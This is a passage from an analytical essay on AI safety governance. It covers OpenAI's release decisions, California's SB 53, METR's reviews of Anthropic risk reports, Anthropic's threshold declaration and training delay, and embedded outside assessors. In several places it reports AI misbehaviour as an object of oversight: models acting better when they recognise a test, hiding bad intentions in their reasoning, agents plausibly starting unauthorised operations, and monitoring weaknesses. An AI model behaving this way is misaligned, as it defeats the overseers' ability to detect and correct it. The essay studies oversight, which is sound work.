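The framework gave OpenAI grounds for the decision. A Critical model needs safeguards against misaligned actions, and in September OpenAI had cited Astra's tendency to stay within its authorised scope as one such protection. A successor that stayed within scope less reliably would have had a weaker case for release. But the April 2025 text sets no pass mark for staying within scope. OpenAI says that since the July attack it has strengthened its alignment requirements and introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. The attack therefore probably explains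 the decision better than the framework does, because it led OpenAI to tighten the standards that the model failed to meet.

The press seems to have reported the decision rather than caused it, and OpenAI attributes the delay to its own standards, not to a government request. OpenAI probably also gave up less by delaying this model than it would have by delaying its predecessor, because it had released GPT-6 Astra only a few weeks earlier.

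### What California's SB 53 adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns parts of a voluntary framework into a legal duty. Nolan says major AI companies must publish a framework describing how they will prevent catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. A company can still change its framework, but it breaks the law if it doesn't publish one, doesn't follow it, or makes misleading statements about whether it has followed it. According to Johnston, the minimum is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

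California's Attorney General enforces the law. According to Gallagher, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation and OpenAI is worth $730 billion, so a single maximum fine would be like charging $1 to someone with $730,000. A company might worry more about a court case if it had to hand over internal documents.

The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex could have been the first test of SB 53, with a court deciding whether OpenAI's wording was really ambiguous. The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. As of December 2026, there appears to have been no public enforcement action under the law.

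It has since become less clear which of OpenAI's documents the law covers. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets its obligations under SB 53 and European rules, and said that the Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. If only the newer document counts under SB 53, OpenAI could break a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework without breaking the law, provided it did not mislead anyone about it. Anthropic had published a separate compliance document shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher calls that document significantly thinner than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and says that it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels.

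A law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less. Gallagher therefore wants specialists outside the companies to write minimum standards under government oversight, as happens in American financial accounting. Gallagher also reports the view of Dean Ball, who sees the law's flexibility as a strength because the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. SB 53 may not last, since the White House recommended in March 2026 that federal law override state AI laws and proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place.

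A legally required notice period, like the one that would make Anthropic's policy harder to weaken, would keep the flexibility Ball values. A notice period that also covered new interpretations would have required OpenAI to publish its reading of the misalignment requirement well before it launched GPT-5.3-Codex.

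## METR's reviews of Anthropic and the decisions that followed

Outside assessors had little visible effect on OpenAI's three release decisions. At Anthropic, METR examined the company's thinking about risk five times in just over a year, so outsiders can compare METR's objections with what the company did next. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, funded by donations. According to its *Featured Research*, it takes no payment for assessing risks, but Anthropic and other developers give it free access to their models and tokens. The evaluations it lists there as done without any company's involvement all concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. METR can study Anthropic's internal reasoning only when Anthropic gives it access.

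METR's conclusions became less comfortable for the company over time:

| Date | What METR examined | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Pilot sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| 12 March 2026 | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
| 8 May 2026 | Section on automated research in the February risk report | Agreed with the conclusion, but thought the evidence inadequate |
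| 20 October 2026 | August risk report | The public version understated how much progress had sped up |
| 5 November 2026 | Internal data on the pace of Anthropic's research | Progress was about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI |

### Reviews that changed documents

The pilot report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model might take on its own initiative. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company's announcement, described the exercise as practice for duties that its Responsible Scaling Policy might later impose. Anthropic published METR's review alongside one by its own staff. METR noted in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that it had read drafts both with and without Anthropic's redactions. It could therefore check whether the redacted passages undermined the argument, which readers of only the redacted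 version cannot do. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment. But because METR was commenting on drafts, any changes it prompted at that stage were made before the public had a version to compare.

The report on Opus 4.6 gives outsiders more information because METR reviewed two versions of it. Anthropic dated the original 11 February 2026 and sent METR a revised version on 3 March. METR again read the unredacted text for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the March one, but advised readers to use its review of the original. That advice answers Manheim and colleagues' objection to silent repairs.

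The main disagreement was about Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in ordinary use, and METR thought this might have made the results less reliable. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It recommended that Anthropic investigate more closely whether models notice they are being tested and whether they disguise bad intentions in their reasoning.

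METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An assessor who had to clear the model before release would not have had that evidence, and so would have had a weaker case for agreeing with Anthropic. METR's review came too late to affect the release.

METR most strongly criticized the argument about automated research. Anthropic had claimed there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of its own employees, in which it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

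A small survey can establish little. In a hypothetical survey where 20 randomly chosen employees all say that a model cannot do their job, as many as 14% of the whole staff could still think that it can, by the usual 95% standard. If one of the 20 had not answered, the figure would be 15%. The miscount would barely change the result, but no reader of Anthropic's summary could have found the error.

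METR's more important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could do all of the research itself. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had considered only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion for other reasons, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field.

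METR judged Anthropic's case inadequate, but that judgment did not require any particular response. Anthropic's own executives decide whether a risk report is good enough. The May review therefore falls short of the standard set by Jin and colleagues, who hold that an audit requires consequences. Anthropic did respond in writing, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed the changes. The report contained no redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on private evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep that evidence private.

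These reviews improved what Anthropic told the public about risk, but no public evidence suggests that they changed a release, a safeguard or a training plan. In March, METR also tested Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents. It reported weaknesses, along with reasons to think that they would be hard for current models to exploit.

In May, METR had asked for evidence that would give earlier warning of faster progress, and the August risk report contained some. According to the blog post *AI hallucinating misleading information*, Anthropic showed that its models were improving at an increasing pace but maintained that its threshold had not been met. Anthropic may have included these figures because of METR, or because it could not apply its reworded threshold without them. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found the company noticeably less sure than before that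 the risk from automated research was low. Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between strong models.

In October, after reading Anthropic's public August report, a private version and other unpublished data, METR concluded that Anthropic had given readers the wrong impression of the facts. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In May METR had faulted the argument but accepted the conclusion.

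Anthropic did not visibly punish METR for its criticism. Three months after the May review, it gave METR far more data than before, and in October it let a separate METR team work inside the company. An assessor that can publish a damaging review and keep its access is in a much better position than a Vietnamese delegate whom the party can decline to renominate, though Anthropic still decided whether to invite METR back.

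### The assessment of 5 November

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A sharp acceleration could produce dangerous capabilities before anyone had prepared for them. According to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, the evidence included measurements from pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, and from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it improves by trial and error. METR also saw how much computing power each area used, read Anthropic's analyses of the acceleration and its forecasts for future models, and interviewed staff.

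The most valuable items may have been the scores for models Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* names three recent ones. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Someone working only from released models would have had a less complete and less current picture.

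METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. It found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), a pace that would fit about two years of progress at the earlier rate into one.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval, presumably because the interval cannot account for faults in the index or the comparison. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI may be improving unusually fast. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow. If its normal rate was 20%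 higher than the one METR measured, the estimated speed-up would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, and that the index had at times understated the models' real-world effect.

According to METR's summary, most of the people who worked on the assessment accepted the estimate of roughly double, but considerable disagreement remained. They found no obstacle in computing power, data or methods that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. Their view of the possible obstacles had changed several times as they learned more, and they said they were not confident in it.

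METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It estimated, with great uncertainty, that about 80% of the current acceleration came from using AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On a simple reading, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase over Anthropic's old rate of progress, so without AI the company would still be progressing at about 1.2 times that rate. Its research would then be about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI.

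Employees reported a much larger effect. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers and partly because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. For example, if AI makes half of a project 12 times as fast but the other half is spent waiting for experiments that take as long as before, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

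The estimate also could not settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for automated research. One way to cross it was for overall AI progress to double, and the estimate of 1.9 was just short of 2, with an interval that extended well to either side. The answer also depended on how much of the change to attribute to AI and whether the acceleration was likely to cause further acceleration. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold earlier. After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thought it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed it, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

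### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk without Anthropic's approval, and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR gave less detail about the terms in the summaries of its two spring reviews, where it described what it saw but not whether Anthropic could have stopped publication.

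Anthropic used the right to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including, according to Mowshowitz, the analysis of possible obstacles to further progress. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It conceded that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, and that even people who had seen the hidden evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

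Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, gave the company's reasons for the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risk METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made it harder to check METR's work, and said the company was still weighing the decision.

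The argument about a roadmap is a good one, because if a report identified a technique that had doubled the pace of research, rivals would probably copy it. But the same argument would justify hiding almost any important evidence about acceleration, including evidence that was merely embarrassing, and readers cannot tell which kind Anthropic removed. The argument also applies only to publication. Anthropic could still show the evidence to a second assessor or a government agency, which could check METR's judgement without giving anything to rivals.

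Several facts make METR's conclusion easier to accept. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it apparently changed its mind. The conclusion was also less favourable to Anthropic than the August report, and Anthropic did not prevent METR from publishing it. METR's dependence on Anthropic for access would, if anything, have encouraged a milder conclusion. None of this shows that METR interpreted the data correctly, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates.

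### The prospectus, the threshold and the delay

While METR was working, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. To do this, an American company must file a prospectus describing its business and the risks to investors. Anthropic's filings matter here because they are dated and investors can sue over false statements in them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic files its prospectus publicly and reports that it has delayed pre-training of a new model |
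| 29 October | METR's 11-week assessment ends |
| 2 November | Anthropic amends the prospectus and warns that it might meet the threshold for automated research imminently |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment and finds it plausible that Anthropic crossed the threshold earlier |
| 9 November | Anthropic announces Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, with a system card for Mythos 5.2 |
| 10 November | Anthropic determines that it has met the threshold |
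| 30 November | Anthropic announces a training delay of at least six weeks and a trial of a 14-day rule |

The delay described in the October prospectus lasted more than a month. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), Anthropic wanted to better protect its model weights and other intellectual property before proceeding. It warned investors that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) gives the dates of the filing and its amendment.

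Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in an essay on 30 November. He said the company had raised the security and alignment standards it wanted to meet before starting, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was now moving more than 100 others.

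Anthropic also said it would experiment with giving researchers 14 days to examine a newly trained model that advanced its capabilities before using the model to help build more powerful successors. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that the company had postponed general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another while tests continued.

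These are changes in conduct, unlike the corrections that followed the spring reviews. They also put the company at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei pointed out that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead.

The 14-day rule is a smaller sacrifice, since staff can keep using older models while they wait. Anthropic finished training Models 2, 3 and 4 between July and October, so successive models were perhaps one to two months apart, and two weeks is a noticeable part of that interval. Amodei wanted the law to require 60 to 90 days. At its recent pace, Anthropic could then finish a new model before it was allowed to use the previous one for such work.

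### Why Anthropic acted when it did

In August, Anthropic said it had not crossed the threshold, but it reversed that judgement five days after METR published. If the reversal had been equally likely on any day from October to December, it would have had about a 5% chance of falling within those five days, but the date was hardly random. The same data could have led METR and Anthropic to similar conclusions at the same time, and both were working shortly before a share sale that Anthropic planned for November.

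The amended prospectus shows that Anthropic expected the change before METR's report came out, but METR may still have influenced that view. Anthropic had to read the report to redact it, so it probably knew the conclusions by 2 November, four days after the assessment ended and three days before publication. METR's influence should therefore be judged from when Anthropic first learned what METR thought, rather than from the publication date, but when Anthropic learned this is not public.

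Anthropic's own analysis could be enough to explain the determination, even without METR's review. Its published estimates of the acceleration were already approaching a doubling. The Opus 5.5 system card put it at 1.5 or more, according to Mowshowitz, and the Haiku 5.5 card put it at 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, whose scores Anthropic already had. Anthropic's August report described the situation in mid-July, before the company had finished training Models 3 and 4, so it could honestly have reached a different conclusion by November. McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that Anthropic had started the process because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

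This explanation accounts for why Anthropic would have had to declare the threshold met sooner or later, but it accounts less well for the date. On 5 November McCandlish promised an analysis of where the company stood against its policy "in the coming weeks", yet Anthropic made the determination five days later. And if METR was right that the August report understated the acceleration, new models cannot be the whole reason Anthropic changed its mind.

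Securities law gave Anthropic another motive. If it had sold shares without mentioning the threshold and METR had then published its finding, investors who lost money could have argued that the company had hidden something important from them. A careful lawyer would have wanted a warning in the prospectus even if the staff were unsure, which fits the word "imminently" well. The National Law Review notes that companies also revise such filings in response to regulators' questions, new business developments or their managers' own choices, so an amendment alone does not show why a company made it.

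Legal risk explains the disclosures better than the delay. Fear of lawsuits gives a company a reason to tell investors about a dangerous model, but not much reason to delay training the next one. Anthropic's policy did not clearly require a delay either, because its promises to delay depend on what competitors are doing.

Announcing a delay was also good publicity, because Amodei had called in September for the industry to slow down, and after METR's report the press described Anthropic as speeding up. The determination may also have appealed to some investors. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to rivals if this fails. An investor who accepts this plan might see crossing the threshold as progress.

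However, a company interested only in appearances could have made a smaller sacrifice than postponing its next model. Mowshowitz also took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow the frontier on its own, but five weeks later Anthropic announced a substantial delay that did not depend on its rivals. Anthropic may have changed its plan, or it may distinguish between slowing down for everyone's sake and waiting until its own security is ready. The October delay supports the second explanation, because Anthropic had also made that one for security and without waiting for rivals.

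METR's work probably affected when Anthropic declared the threshold met, and made that declaration harder to delay. METR could publish a contrary view based on Anthropic's own data, which nobody outside the company had been able to do before. METR is less likely to have changed whether Anthropic would make the declaration at all. By the counterfactual test, this is real but fairly modest oversight, since an earlier declaration matters only as much as the duties that come with it.

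METR's influence on the training delay is more doubtful. Anthropic had already delayed pre-training for security reasons before the assessment ended, and the November delay was also largely about security, along with alignment, whereas METR had been measuring the pace of research. The 14-day rule is closer to METR's work because it deals directly with new models helping to build their successors. If METR's findings changed anything in the November announcement, it was most likely this rule, although Anthropic would have seen the same danger in its own data.

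Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 four days after METR published its assessment, and there is no public evidence that the assessment delayed the release or added a safeguard. An alarming finding about the company's overall pace therefore did not, by itself, stop the next product. The release does not show that Anthropic ignored an objection, because METR had not been asked to clear those models.

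Internal documents could settle much of this, especially a draft of the determination from before METR shared its conclusions, or a record of who first proposed the delay and what evidence they cited. METR's effect was small if Anthropic's staff had recommended both the determination and the delay by September, and large if they had argued in October that the threshold was still some way off and changed their minds after reading METR's draft. Anthropic has published neither document, and the redactions hide some of the evidence that staff would have been arguing about.

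No outsider saw the original training date either, so a company can announce a six-week delay when it would not have been ready in November anyway, perhaps because it lacked chips or data. The October and November delays may also overlap. If November was already the postponed date, Anthropic has put off its next model by more than ten weeks in total, but if it described part of the same postponement twice, the second announcement added much less.

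Anthropic's defenders can reply that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk is a strong reason to believe the October delay happened, since inventing it would have exposed the company to lawsuits for very little benefit. It is a weaker reason to believe the stated motive, because a delay can have several causes and a plaintiff would struggle to prove that security was not one of them. The November dates come from an essay, not the October filing, though a company selling shares takes some risk with any false public statement about its business. Anthropic could have removed most of the doubt by giving METR a dated copy of its training schedule in August, when METR was already reading the company's forecasts for future models.

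## Assessors placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's 11-week study of Anthropic was a single project. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised a more lasting arrangement, in which outside assessors would work in the company's offices. The companies call them embedded evaluators or embedded assessors. They are supposed to have employee-level access, meaning roughly the same access to systems, documents and colleagues as staff doing similar work. An outsider with that much access does not have to guess which documents to ask for, and may notice a problem that nobody at the company thought to mention.

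### How outsiders worked before

OpenAI used to describe a modest role for outsiders. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presented third-party assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. An assessor who only checks claims may never look for dangers the company has made no claims about.

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR ran a broader study of whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and to private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then chose which non-public facts METR could disclose in its public report. That report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*,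 concluded that the agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but could not make them very hard to stop.

None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit some reports for approval. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response.

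Any company could have left silently at any time before it approved the use of its information, so one that disliked its private report could have dropped out without readers knowing it had taken part. METR admitted that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on safety. METR explained that its work relies on strong relationships with the companies, and that this influenced the design of the exercise and some of its smaller decisions.

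The terms got worse again in June, when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's text. METR said both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. METR also said it had not changed any conclusion or softened its tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

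That evaluation also gave METR an argument for placing assessors inside AI companies. OpenAI had detected some bad behaviour by the model and told METR about it, which reassured METR. But if a later model seemed to behave better, METR would not know whether it had improved or had learned to avoid detection. METR thought a traditional pre-release test could not settle this, because an assessor would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

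The investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face gave outsiders a closer look at OpenAI, but very little time. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit first had two days on site, and two more invitations brought the total to six days, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. Together, the three had at most 18 working days on site. For METR's later study of Anthropic, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or roughly 140 working days. The team also held about fifteen interviews.

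The three investigators had more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Their report conceded that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A person can check the incidents an agent flags but will probably never look at those it misses, so the investigation is better evidence that the incidents it found happened than that there were no others.

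The public learned much more about the attack from the investigation, but the investigation's effect on OpenAI's decisions is unclear. METR published its findings in late August, after OpenAI had announced its two-week pause in training. OpenAI may have heard the findings earlier, but no public evidence connects them to the pause.

### The September pledges and the White House Accord

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to admitting them. The company later described this as a commitment to "stronger independent, third-party assessment of our models and safety practices". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators. Altman's critics have held him to the phrase "employee-like access".

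Employees' access varies with their jobs, so the phrase can be read in different ways. In October, METR suggested a more precise standard, quoted in Mother Jones, under which assessors would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". By that standard, an assessor studying a training run would need access to the training code but not, for example, to the company's payroll.

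On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In Anthropic's paraphrase, the companies pledged to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". OpenAI said that "we agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls". NDTV Profit reported that month that the accord was voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

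Under either paraphrase, a company could keep the promise without giving anyone an employee's access, for example by hiring a firm to review a few safety controls for a week. The accord is therefore much easier to meet than the pledges of 12 September.

### What Anthropic agreed with METR

Before signing any agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Reuters reported this in the week of Anthropic's announcement, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. METR may have had some bargaining power. The day before the announcement, it publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be transparent about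 redactions and limits on access.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch article. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators stationing permanent inspectors at the largest banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because a bank cannot choose its regulator or ask the inspectors to leave.

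METR is the only assessor with this much access. Anthropic plans three tiers of assessors. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish, while those in the middle tier will receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. This gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic while judging its work, even if neither side intends that.

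The embedded programme's redaction terms look better than those of METR's earlier study, in which Anthropic could remove any non-public information. The programme allows redactions only in narrowly defined categories, which UA.News lists as customer data, legally privileged information, and details of model architecture. NDTV says METR cannot see any of the three at all, which would be a tighter restriction. Much also depends on what counts as architecture, since a broad reading could cover some of the techniques that make research faster.

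### What OpenAI agreed with four assessors

OpenAI announced its programme a month later, on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI at around the same time, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House Accord. It also said they would uncover failures it might not have anticipated, which is more ambitious than confirming its own claims.

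Apollo Research will study whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

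Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in trained models. Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, but Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

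| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | No end date reported | Apollo Research: four months. Transluce: six weeks from early December. METR and Goodfire: not reported |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | A separate, agreed subject for each assessor |
| Internal messages | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk teams; Slack not specifically reported | No access to Slack |
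| Choice of interviewees | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | OpenAI approves a list of staff for Apollo Research, which can ask to add others |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential or other non-public information |
| Veto | None over findings on risks, incidents and practices | No general veto reported, but Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
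| Right to disclose redactions | METR can disclose and publicly dispute them | Apollo Research and Transluce can explain how redactions affected their conclusions |
| Payment | None, but METR accepts free access and tokens | None for METR or Transluce; not reported for the others |
| Checking the company's own commitments | Apparently allowed, since METR can report on practices | Not part of any of the four assessments |

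If all six of Apollo Research's staff work full-time on OpenAI's programme for four months, they will put in about 100 weeks of work, nearly four times as much as METR did in its earlier study of Anthropic. The programme is limited less by its size than by what the assessors can look at and whom they can talk to. None of the assessors has the task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which Mowshowitz considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. They could complete any of the four projects without investigating a question like the one in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, which concerned what OpenAI's framework required and whether the company had done it.

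Transluce's terms with OpenAI are the easiest to examine because Transluce published them in detail. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI some reason to grant requests, since readers will learn of any refusal.

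The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more serious. Dangerous behaviour may well appear first in a company's newest model, and outsiders have no other way to learn about an unreleased model. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception in such a model, it could not publish the result. It would still give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also take disputes to the committee. The committee could overrule the executives, although the public might never find out.

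Meng asked whether authoritarian parliaments give anyone a new power. For outside assessors, the answer differs between the two companies. METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic without permission. Transluce can go directly to a board committee at OpenAI and, apart from the restrictions, has editorial control over its report. No reported term lets an assessor delay a release at either company.

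### Facts learned from employees

Assessors need to talk to staff because documents rarely show that an engineer thinks a safety test is worthless. Apollo Research can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If another employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report published by Boise State Public Radio. Such an employee therefore cannot raise a concern with the assessors without the company's knowledge.

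Suppose that ten of the 200 people who work on a model know about a serious problem. An assessor who interviewed 15 of the 200 at random would have about a 55% chance of meeting at least one of the ten. If the assessor instead picked the 15 at random from a list of 40 people approved by the company, the chance would fall to 38% if the list included only one of the ten, and to zero if it included none. This could happen even if the company was not hiding anything, because a manager drawing up the list would naturally choose the people who designed a safeguard and might not think of the junior engineer who saw it fail.

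OpenAI also lets Apollo Research publish a fact from these conversations only if Apollo Research establishes it independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

For example, an employee might tell the assessors that someone switched off a monitoring system for a week. If OpenAI attests to this, the assessors can publish it. If OpenAI declines to attest but the system's logs show the gap, they can publish what they found in the logs, unless OpenAI redacts it as confidential. OpenAI has agreed not to request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI declines and the assessors find no logs, they can report that OpenAI refused an attestation that mattered to their conclusions, but not that an employee said the monitor was off.

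The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be mistaken and an assessor who printed every rumour would mislead readers. But when OpenAI refuses, readers cannot tell whether the claim was false, true but confidential, or true and embarrassing. A refusal would be more informative if OpenAI had to give a reason or tell the board committee whether the claim was true. As things stand, many refusals in a report would be a warning sign, but readers would not know what to worry about.

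### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Whether employees will speak to assessors depends partly on what they think will happen to them afterwards. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had helped with the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

OpenAI said its own investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement of 9 October in which OpenAI said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, but did not explain how. OpenAI denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*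 quotes an earlier Wall Street Journal report, in which people familiar with the matter said the researchers were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

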